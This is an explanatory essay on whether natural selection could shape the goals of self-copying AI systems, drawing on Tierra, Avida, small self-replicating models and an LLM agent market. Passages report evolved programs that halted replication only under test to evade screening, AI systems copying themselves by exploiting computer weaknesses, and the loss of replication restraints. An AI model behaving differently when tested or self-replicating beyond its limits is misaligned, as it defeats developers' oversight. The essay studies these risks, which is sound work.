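# Would natural selection act on the goals of AI systems that copy and modify themselves?

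## What would it mean for AI goals to evolve?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited features become more common because their carriers leave more descendants. Biologists developed the idea to explain plants and animals, but some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers now ask whether it would also act on AI systems, since these systems are software and software can copy itself. If the copies had different goals, then after many rounds of copying the most common goals might be the ones that had led to the most copying, whatever the first designers intended.

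One side of the dispute holds that a machine can copy itself so exactly that selection has no variation to act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about self-copying molecular machines in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). If their building instructions are encrypted so that one flipped bit scrambles the whole, a copying error makes the instructions useless rather than slightly different. The other side holds that selection occurs wherever competitors pass on their characteristics, whatever they are made of. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence* (2004), a mailing-list reply to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's view, Perry Metzger wrote, "Evolution doesn't require genetic material and literal inheritance to work." Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took this second position in a 2026 PNAS paper. Their abstract, reprinted in The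 Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

Whether natural selection acts on AI goals matters for safety testing. A developer tests an AI model before release, and the results apply to that model. If every later copy is identical, the developer also learns much about the copies by testing the original. But if copies inherit changes and some multiply faster as a result, a system that passed its tests could have descendants with goals that nobody examined. Rana and Singh (2026), in a letter to PNAS titled *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want the safety question to shift from how capable a model is to "Can this system become a lineage?"

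### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the minimum conditions for natural selection in 1970, and more abstractly in 1985. As Boudry and Friederich summarize them in *The Selfish Machine?*, individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must inherit the features that cause those differences. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic meet all three conditions. Among millions of cells, a few carry a mutation that lets them withstand the drug. The treatment kills most of the others, and the resistant cells divide and pass on the mutation.

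Inheritance is the condition for natural selection that people most easily overlook. Some bacteria survive a dose of antibiotic only because they happened to be dormant when it arrived. Their daughter cells are as vulnerable as the bacteria that died, so the next generation is no more resistant. Yudkowsky gives the example of stars. Long-burning stars are more likely to be around for astronomers to observe, but they don't pass their longevity on to other stars, so nobody expects them to contain intricate machinery for burning longer.

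AI models already differ in how much they are reproduced. Companies run one model on thousands of machines and retire another within months. Lewontin's conditions also don't require a thing to copy itself. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) mentions bus schedules, which engineers improve with genetic algorithms. These programs keep the best timetables, vary them and repeat the process. Selection improves the timetables even though they don't copy themselves. Today's AI models could likewise undergo selection with people doing all the copying. Self-copying would make selection possible without human involvement.

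Variation is more doubtful. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), modern AI systems do not naturally contain heritable variation, because many models are monolithic. That seems right for a finished model, but less so for the prompts and memories used with it, or for modified versions of it.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy the minimal definition, but they think this settles little. They borrow philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian, depending on how accurate the copying is, how consistently small changes in an individual lead to small changes in its success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on chance. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they spread at different rates but have no source of mutation.

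### What counts as a copy

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it learns during training. Copying the weights is only one way for such a system to reproduce, and each way passes on something different.

| Kind of copy | What it inherits | Where a difference can enter | What could make some leave more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate of the weight file | All the weights | Only a storage or transmission fault | Nothing internal, while the files are identical |
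| A new running instance | The weights, plus any prompt, memory and tools handed on | Edits to the prompt, memory or tools | Instructions or notes that lead to more instances |
| A fine-tuned version, which someone trains further on chosen data | The weights as the extra training has altered them | The choice of data | Popularity with users, or a lower running cost |
| A successor that the system writes | Code, training data, design choices | Deliberate redesign, and mistakes in it | More computing power for the designs that do best |

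A language model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent (a model whose output a computer turns into actions) can copy the file that holds them if it has access to the file system. Hintze classifies this kind of reproduction as "replicates; cannot evolve". But Rana and Singh count prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) among the things a system could pass on, so two instances with identical weights could differ in ways their copies inherit. An instance can also pass on what it has learned, a contrast with biological organisms that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses in its account of the PNAS paper.

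AI systems can also acquire features from systems they aren't descended from, as when developers take an improvement from one system and put it into unrelated ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as such sharing increases, because lines of descent no longer compete separately.

Hintze tested a more demanding kind of reproduction with very small language models, of about 1.2 million weights. When prompted, each model writes a program. The surrounding software runs that program, which trains a new model to write the same program, so writing errors become mutations. Hintze followed one line for three generations and drew 20 offspring from each model; 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Every altered offspring failed, because nearly any change to a compact program breaks it (one saved its model under a garbled name, where the software did not look for it). Hintze then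 padded the program with comments, which the computer never executes. An error that turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

This gives each side some support. Random errors in compact code were fatal, much as Yudkowsky's side would expect, but when a program still worked after a change, its copies inherited it.

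### Selection, drift, training and deliberation

Goals in a population of AI systems could change by selection, and also in other ways that people loosely call evolution.

Under selection the make-up of the population changes while each individual may stay exactly as it was. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, have a model that makes this plain. Every individual inherits a fixed probability of choosing action *a* over action *b*, and only those whose action suits the environment in that generation reproduce. Suppose, to put in some numbers, that half the population chooses *a* with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4, an average of 0.6. If *a* turns out to be the right action, the first group leaves twice as many offspring as the second and makes up two-thirds of the next generation. The average rises to about 0.67, though no individual has changed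 its mind. (The Price equation gives the general form of this calculation.)

Random drift is change without any such advantage. One variant may leave more copies than another by chance, and harmless errors may accumulate in a lineage. Some of Hintze's lineages show such errors accumulating. One lineage carried a table of instructions for catching falling blocks in a simple game, and selection on the game score brought it to perfect play by step 107. Another carried 100 questions with their answers, which did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the question-and-answer lines had mutated and the model answered only 84 of the questions. A goal that made no difference to copying could decay in the same way, without competition. Distinguishing drift from selection takes some care, though. A third lineage carried a short story that no model ever read, and two deletions cut it from 2,141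 to 1,282 bytes. The story's content was irrelevant, but shortening it made every later copy use fewer resources, which did affect selection.

Training works differently, because an optimiser such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights of one model to reduce its errors. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes this too as variation and selection, since a large network begins with many varied weight patterns and training amplifies the useful ones. The analogy is reasonable for what happens inside the network, but the patterns do not leave offspring, and training amplifies them according to how much they reduce error on the training data. Training can therefore give a model a goal that selection among copies never favoured. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) allow for this in *Reply to Boudry* when they describe deception as either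 evolved or emerging from training. An unwanted goal in a model is thus not, on its own, evidence that anything has evolved.

An agent deliberates when it considers what it is doing and revises its aims or its code. A single system can do this once, without a population or descendants. Deliberation can also produce the variants that selection acts on. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a mixture in which AI systems design their descendants and people decide which designs get computing resources. Harris attributes no intentions to the systems, and treats the successor a program produces as a mechanical consequence of the program and the computer it runs on. The mathematics is the same whether a variant began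 as a plan or an accident, provided that later copies inherit it, though the source of the variation does affect how large and how well aimed the changes are.

### What a goal is in a trained network

The goal of a conventional chess program is written in lines of code that score each position, and anyone can copy those lines unchanged. A trained neural network has no such lines, and its tendencies come from all its trained weights together. Its goal is whatever its behaviour steadily works towards, whether or not anything in the system explicitly represents it. Observers have to infer that goal from behaviour, as they do with animals.

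Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goals" misleads when applied to AI. He argues that evolved creatures have drives that hold across contexts and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, while digital systems have narrow, context-dependent goals and no such self. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended talk of AI motivations against a similar complaint by Séb Krier of Google, arguing that people inside the leading laboratories find it useful and predictive. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay adds that the idle chatbot describes AI from about a year earlier, and that current agents do pursue goals over stretches of work.

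For AI goals to evolve, it would be enough that systems have steady tendencies, that copies inherit them, and that the tendencies affect how much copying takes place. Boudry is right that having a goal does not imply wanting to survive, but selection requires neither a self nor a desire to survive. In his own example, a moth's wing pattern deceives predators although the moth understands nothing about it. Boudry's stronger objection is to the third condition. He writes that once a language model is in use, nothing about its future propagation depends on whether it deceives anyone. That claim describes how people currently deploy models, and it could stop being true. It may already be a little too strong, since a company's decision to keep or replace a model depends partly on how users respond to it.

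A goal is also hard to copy exactly because no line of code specifies it. An exact copy of a model's weights can still work towards something else if it has a different prompt, other tools, or a memory containing someone's instructions. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* makes the general point that a fully autonomous AI takes in inputs from a noisy world, so the way its code functions depends partly on that world. Error correction protects the stored information but cannot guarantee the same behaviour everywhere.

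The difficulty is greater with a redesigned successor, because there is no component labelled "goal" to carry across. Whoever builds the new network, human or machine, has to train it and then see how it behaves. Müller and colleagues call this evaluation "phenotypic", meaning that it is based on outward traits, and warn that it may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Breeders did get docile dogs, but they also got unwanted hip and breathing disorders.

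### What the argument needs

Selection can shape AI goals only if copies inherit differences in goals, not just in traits like speed or knowledge of French. Those differences in goals must also be linked to how often a system is copied. The link can be indirect. If users spread one fine-tuned version because it writes good code, they also spread whatever else that version tends to do.

Evolution also needs enough generations, and how many depends on the kind of change. Yudkowsky required faithful inheritance, substantial variation and frequent births, all sustained through many iterations, because he was asking when selection could build complex adaptations. Metzger replied that breeders had transformed wild animals in a dozen generations or fewer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a case that needs only one generation. Self-copying machines are built with a circuit that halts replication,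 and a mutation disables the circuit in one machine's offspring. That line then grows exponentially, although nothing complex has evolved. Losing a restraint would have a similar effect in an AI system, but acquiring a whole set of new drives through chance variation and selection would take far more generations.

The final condition is that nobody intervenes. If an owner notices an unwanted variant and deletes it, that variant cannot spread, even if every other condition holds. The PNAS paper therefore distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection under human control would produce selfish machines, but they agree that AI systems far more intelligent than people and reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems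 copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They say such copying could lead to uncontrolled evolution but is not yet a product of it.

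## Does selection work on software as it does on genes?

People who expect software to evolve start from the fact that Lewontin's conditions don't mention any particular material. In 1983 the biologist Richard Dawkins used the phrase "universal Darwinism" for his conjecture that any life outside the solar system would also evolve by natural selection, according to the blog post *universal darwinism* (2018). In a later talk, which Edge published as the transcript *This Is My Vision of "Life"*, he says that coded information able to copy itself "potentially could be the basis for some kind of Darwinian selection" wherever it arises.

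The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the claim without the "potentially". *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) quotes him as writing that "evolution will occur whenever and wherever three conditions are met". The conditions are replication, variation and differences in fitness, much the same as Lewontin's. The underlying idea, which Dennett calls substrate neutrality, is that selection does not depend on the material, or substrate, in which it takes place, just as long division does not depend on whether it is done in pencil or ink.

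Since the conditions for evolution are abstract, any system of stored information that meets them will evolve, including AI. This answers the objection that only living things evolve, and it shows that software can evolve. Whether a particular kind of software will evolve depends on whether it produces variants, passes them on and copies some more than others. Yudkowsky could fully accept substrate neutrality and still hold that his encrypted machines wouldn't evolve, because he argues that they would have no usable variants.

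Computer viruses copy themselves but have no source of mutation, so they spread without evolving. Even with mutations they might not evolve far, because ordinary machine code is "brittle", as Ray (1991) put it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Almost none of the possible programs work, so a random change to a working one nearly always breaks it, as it did in Hintze's compact programs. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the PNAS paper, says that evolution simulators need only code that competes, "randomly mutates and reproduces". That is true, but in most simulators a programmer had to supply the mutation.

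### Tierra and its parasites

Ray, a biologist, built a simulated computer called Tierra in which programs could survive being changed. Its machine language had only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so flipping any bit produced another valid instruction. To jump to another piece of code, a program searched nearby for a matching pattern instead of using an exact memory address. Ray modelled this on the way protein molecules find each other by shape. He also simulated the computer for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing, whereas Tierra's programs were only data to the machine that ran the simulation.

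He started each run with one hand-written, 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself. Copies competed for processor time and for space in a memory of 60,000 instructions. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began to delete programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

Ray put the copying errors in on purpose, writing that there would be no evolution without mutations at the outset. The system flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copied, so an 80-instruction program would have an error in roughly one of every 12 to 31 offspring. It also flipped bits at random throughout the memory, at a lower rate, and made some instructions give slightly wrong results.

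Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced how one could arise from a single flipped bit. The original program marked the start of its copying routine with one four-part pattern and its own end with another that differed in one place. The mutation turned the first pattern into the second, so the mutant measured its length only up to the start of its copying routine, which was 45 instructions, and produced an offspring without the routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so it found and ran a neighbour's copying routine. Because it had only 45 instructions to copy, it was a better competitor than the program it depended on.

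Programs that resisted these parasites then became common, followed by parasites that got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), Ray had expected to spend years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

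Tierra thus confirms the possibility claim under generous conditions. Ray supplied a working replicator, an error-tolerant programming language and a steady stream of errors, but parasitism evolved without his designing it. He also found that the deliberate errors were not always needed. Once a community had become complex enough, evolution could continue without bit flips or faulty instructions, because the parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs.

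### Complex functions in Avida

Parasitism in Tierra could begin with the loss of a routine. Lenski and colleagues used Avida, a later, similar platform, to test whether random copying errors can also build something complicated. They began with a hand-written program of 50 instructions that could replicate but perform no logical operations. Avida deliberately introduced copying errors that changed, inserted or deleted instructions. Programs received extra processing time, and so copied themselves faster, if they performed any of nine logic functions on numbers from their environment. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and marks every position where they match.

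EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The line of descent from the original program to this one had 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. One harmful step cut fitness by more than half, but EQU appeared at the next step and depended on the harmful one.

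The argument that a random error hardly ever improves a complex design held true in Avida, where most mutations were harmful or neutral. Complex functions still evolved, because selection preserved the rare improvements over many thousands of generations. It also helped that the researchers had chosen to reward simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues found that complex functions evolved from simpler ones, provided that selection favoured the simpler ones as well.

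Selection can also work against variation. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the mutation rate could evolve. Since most mutations do harm, the lineages that stopped mutating did best in the short run, but they then lost the ability to adapt. In other early experiments, programs filled up with useless code because it made a random change less likely to hit anything important. Hintze's padding of comments had the same protective effect, but the useless code in the early experiments evolved.

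### Organisms that stopped copying under test

The most often retold case in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from Charles Ofria, an Avida researcher. To study how programs adapt to high mutation rates, he had to stop them from simply replicating faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

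For a while replication rates stayed flat, and then they rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to halt their replication when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. He then randomized the test inputs, as in the normal environment. Replication rates still crept up, because programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and a program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

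The copying errors were part of the platform, as in all Avida work, but nobody programmed the evasion, and the programs had no concept of a test. The test removed mutants that were fast on its inputs and left those that happened to stop on them. A developer who screens AI systems and discards the failures creates the same kind of selection, if the survivors produce inherited variants. It is harder to say how often this would lead to evasion, because Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising and give no count of the experiments in which a test worked.

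### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's team both began with a replicator that a person had written. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began without one. Its "soup" started as 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. The software repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the halves. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, but some of these copied a byte from one place to another, so a string could overwrite itself or its partner. The experiment had no fitness function, which is a score that decides which strings to keep.

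In 40% of the runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The standard runs included random mutation at a rate of 0.024%, but takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched it off. The strings created variation by rewriting each other, so this is the only experiment in the group where researchers did not have to add copying errors, though they did choose a language in which programs constantly overwrite one another. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter that runs the strings is also fixed.

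The choice of language mattered a lot. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose from random strings. None arose in a modified version of SUBLEQ either, although a 25-byte replicator was possible there. But when the researchers placed a hand-written replicator in either soup, its copies often took over.

The 2024 paper attributed the replicators mainly to this interaction between programs, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers corrected it. In 2024 they could recognize a replicator only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a single string against random data several times in succession and checks how much of it reappears. With interacting programs, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million strings on average. Generating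 fresh strings at random took 29 million if all byte values were equally likely, but only 450,000 if half the bytes were instructions. Interaction was necessary for replicators to spread, since a program that never interacts with another has nothing to copy itself onto, but it was not an especially good way of finding them. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the more elaborate kinds of copying between strings, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

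The finding about spreading is more relevant to AI, because people have already built AI systems and copy them in large numbers, so these systems don't have to arise from random bytes.

### Language-model agents in a market

These experiments used tiny programs in artificial languages, which leaves open whether anything similar happens to modern AI systems. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial language model. Each run had 20 agents that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

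Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but it paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The researchers removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had been given the payment rules, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so no agent could have planned its way to a better result.

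At the start the two markets were about equally harsh. An agent with the average starting accuracy of 37% could expect to lose about 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and an agent with average token use lost about 209 in the token market. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition, and found these averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Founders with surviving descendants, of 20 |
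|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The prompts changed accordingly. Late in the accuracy market they included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations, while those late in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

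Getting there took surprisingly little copying. The accuracy market replaced fewer than one agent per round, or about 19 in a whole run, so an average run did not replace its full population once. Avida needed thousands of generations. Part of the reason is probably that prompts in ordinary English don't break easily when they are rewritten. In 15,000 turns, no agent failed to submit an answer, however the model had rewritten its prompt. The objection that random changes almost always break a complex design has much less force when a language model makes the changes and the inherited material is prose.

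### What the neutral condition rules out

A trend in a population is not always due to selection. If a language model tends to make prompts longer and more careful whenever it rewrites them, accuracy will rise even if success has no influence on which prompts get copied. The researchers used the neutral condition, which had no payments or bankruptcies, to test for this. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. Variation and inheritance remained, but an agent's performance did not affect its chance of being copied.

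Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%, and token use rose from 310 to 383. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have been somewhat biased towards elaborate prompts. They therefore compared the final round of each market with the final round of the neutral runs. The token market ended far below the neutral runs in both accuracy and token use, even though any such bias would have raised both. The accuracy market ended with significantly higher accuracy than the neutral runs, 94% against 67%. It also used more tokens, 443 against 383, but chance could explain the difference. They therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

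Even the size of the rise in accuracy credited to selection is partly uncertain. Not all 57 percentage points should be credited to selection, because accuracy rose by 29 points without it. But subtracting those 29 points may understate selection's effect, because the neutral runs replaced agents more than twice as often as the accuracy market did, which gave any bias in the rewriting more opportunity to build up.

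Pilgrim and colleagues cite an earlier study that lacked such a control. In that 2024 study, by Vallinder and Hughes, language-model agents played a donation game for ten generations, and the better-performing half survived each time. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Without a neutral condition, Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether selection caused these changes or each model tended to write new strategies of a certain kind.

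### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though that market did not reward wrong answers. When two traits share a mechanism, selection on one also changes the other. Biologists call these correlated traits. Accuracy and token use are correlated because a language model is much more likely to multiply five-digit numbers correctly if it writes out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral runs, so it comes from the model and not from either market.

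Mutations in Avida's programs had similar side effects. Of the 23 mutations that completed the EQU function, 20 also removed at least one logic function that the parent program could perform. Selection favoured those mutations for their total effect on copying.

An AI system's goals could likewise change as a side effect of selection for something else. Pilgrim and colleagues chose their task because of the well-known link between working steps and accuracy, but they point out that other correlations may be much harder to foresee. They cite the finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned in unrelated ways.

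### How far the market result reaches

Pilgrim and colleagues supplied both the copying and the variation, so no agent reproduced itself and no prompt changed by accident. The rewriting did not take success into account, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that proposes changes meant to improve its own code. They adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot, and they used one model and one kind of task. Because the agents never traded or communicated, Pilgrim and colleagues liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The design resembles what companies do when they try several prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy the rest. But a company would probably notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the danger is greater for work that nobody checks.

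The agents changed in whether they wrote out their reasoning or answered at once, but their goals did not evolve in any clear sense. They all ran on identical weights and consistently worked towards submitting a number. In the token market, prompts told agents to be quick and silent, and without written steps they usually got the multiplication wrong. One could argue that getting the right number was also a goal and that this market removed it, but nothing indicates that its agents came to aim at wrong answers.

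## How strong would the selection be?

Whether selection could reshape AI goals depends on its speed as well as on Lewontin's conditions. Selection needed thousands of generations in Avida but less than one in the accuracy market. Metzger thought the conditions were enough. He claimed in the 2004 exchange that limited resources and several competitors able to pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure, and that removing it would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation".

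Yudkowsky quoted this claim three years later in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* and asked how much selection pressure there would be. The comparison with gravity suits his reply rather well, because gravity pulls any two pebbles on a beach toward each other, but far too weakly to move them.

### The Price equation

Yudkowsky's answer relies on the Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price. It gives the change in the average of any feature from one generation to the next:

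Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's numerical value for the feature, w is the number of copies that individual leaves, and a bar marks the population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, found by multiplying each individual's distance from the average w by its distance from the average z and averaging the products. E is also an average, and the Δz in the second term is the difference in z between an individual and its copies.

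The first term is the effect of selection. In the example based on Lo and Zhao's model, half the population chose the right action with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.4. Those probabilities serve as both z and w. Their covariance is 0.04, and dividing it by the average w, 0.6, gives the rise of about 0.067.

Here the feature is fitness itself, so the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative. Harris uses this to derive a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. The second term accounts for mutation by measuring how copies differ from their originals.

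Suppose that 10% of a population of AI agents tend to start extra copies of themselves, and so leave 3% more copies than the others. Let z be 1 for agents with this tendency and 0 for the rest. The selection term is about 0.0027, so if every copy inherits the tendency, its share rises from 10% to 10.27% in one generation. But if 5% of those agents' copies lose the tendency, perhaps because a memory file isn't carried over, the second term is about −0.0051 and the share falls from 10% to 9.76%. If this continued, the tendency would eventually disappear, even though selection favoured it in every generation.

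The second term can also push a feature upwards without any selection, as biased rewriting may have done in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs.

The design that makes the most copies can still lose if too many of them don't work. Harris describes this effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest" and which experiments on viruses have confirmed. If one AI design makes three copies per generation and half of them work, it leaves 1.5 working copies on average. A second design that makes only two copies, 90% of which work, leaves 1.8, so it eventually takes over.

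Selection depends only on success relative to the rest of the population. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because members of the species without it benefit just as much. Similarly, an AI agent might be so useful that its owner buys more computers for every agent alike, and that agent's share would stay the same.

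### Covariance and correlation

A feature can predict reproduction perfectly and still hardly change. Correlation measures how reliably one quantity goes with another, whatever the size of the differences. Covariance also depends on that size, because it equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations (the typical spreads) of both quantities. (Yudkowsky's essay describes correlation as covariance divided by variance, which is a slip, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

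His example has one quantity ranging from 0 to 9 and another ranging only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. In terms of copying, suppose half a population have z = 0 and leave 50.0001 copies each, while the other half have z = 9 and leave 50.0009. The correlation is perfect, but the average of z rises by only 0.000036 per generation. If the two halves left 46 and 55 copies instead, the correlation would still be perfect, but the average would rise by 0.40, about 11,000 times as fast.

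Selection on AI goals would be weak if all the copies had nearly the same goals, or if an AI's goals had little effect on how often it was copied. For example, if a company ran exactly 1,000 copies of every version, however each one performed, there would be no selection among those versions.

### How fast an advantage spreads

Metzger answered the point about small differences by writing that even slight advantages lead to large changes in the long run, which he called the "compound interest effect". The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a variant starts as 1 in 1,000 of a population and leaves 3% more copies than the others each generation. Its ratio to the others starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation, so it makes up half the population after about 234 generations.

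| Extra copies per generation | Generations from 1 in 1,000 to half | Generations from 1 in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,910 | 13,822 |
| 1% | 694 | 1,388 |
| 3% | 234 | 467 |
| 10% | 72 | 145 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 |

Starting a thousand times rarer only doubles the wait, while a tenfold smaller advantage makes it nearly ten times as long.

Spreading to the whole population takes longer, because the old version declines as gradually as the new one rose. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the formula 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. A gene with a 3% advantage would need 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. For a 1% advantage in a population of a million, the formula gives 2,763 generations. *Evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007), a blog post that draws on a textbook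 by Wen-Hsiung Li, gives 2,900 for the same case and stresses that this is a short time geologically.

Most new variants die out before taking over, even when they are better. A single mutant may leave no offspring through bad luck, and its chance of taking over is only about twice its advantage (2s), or 6% for a 3% advantage. A commenter on *Seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways* points out that this rule works only for small advantages in very large populations. For a variant that leaves twice as many copies, the rule would give an impossible 200%, whereas the fuller formula in the comment gives about 86%. An AI developer can avoid the risk of early loss by installing a new version on a thousand machines at once. Yudkowsky similarly contrasts genes, which spread only through their own replication, with a profitable business, which investors can expand and rivals can imitate.

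### What complex adaptations require

Yudkowsky argued that complex adaptations evolve slowly because their many parts depend on each other, though he did not deny that advantages compound. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%. A new copy of B then has about one chance in a thousand of spreading through the population, so A has to become common first. If each step takes about a thousand generations, an adaptation with many parts takes a very long time, and every part must survive copying while the later ones spread.

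His 2007 list of conditions follows from this. Things must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and distant descendants must still inherit them accurately. A significant fraction of the breeding population must be newly born at frequent intervals, and all of this must repeat many times. *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which reprints a summary of the argument, adds that new variation must keep arriving.

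Corporations fail this test mainly because they don't pass on enough of their character. They compete, die and sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and they can't be copied into the spin-off. If each spin-off inherits half of what made its parent distinctive, only one-sixteenth remains after four generations. Yudkowsky concludes that with so little resemblance left, selection can accumulate over four generations at most. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation.

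Companies nevertheless have complicated features, which Yudkowsky attributes to the people who design them. Bankruptcy removes some bad designs, but it adds only a few bits of information (one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options), while a designer may supply a thousand. Metzger had listed companies among the things that evolve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests a possible defense of this claim, that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. The idea would then be the replicator, and the strength of selection would depend on how accurately companies copy it.

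### Nanodevices and the resource limit

Self-copying nanodevices would have the opposite problem, because their copies could be too accurate. Yudkowsky assumes that encryption makes any error in their instructions useless, which leaves only errors in the machinery. A robot arm might leave one carbon atom out of its offspring's arm, which would then make the same omission when it built the next one. He compares such errors to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. In his example, the error happens to help, because the altered device needs one atom fewer and so copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000.

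The faster variant's advantage is one part in a hundred million, so it gains one doubling on its rivals for every hundred million doublings. To grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population, it would have to gain about ten. This would take about a billion doublings, or roughly 30,000 years.

The devices would run out of material long before then. If the first replicator had a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, roughly that of a bacterium, its descendants would reach the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings, or about a day and a half at 1,000 seconds per doubling. In that time the share of the faster variant would have grown by less than one part in a million. The rest of the visible universe, with perhaps 10⁵³ kg of ordinary matter, would provide fewer than 100 more doublings even if the devices could reach all of it.

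Whether 132 generations are too few for a variant to spread widely depends on the size of its advantage. A variant that starts at 1 in 1,000 and leaves 3% more copies each generation would reach only about 5% of the population in that time. With a 10% advantage, it would reach more than 99%. The resource limit therefore protects only against variants with small advantages.

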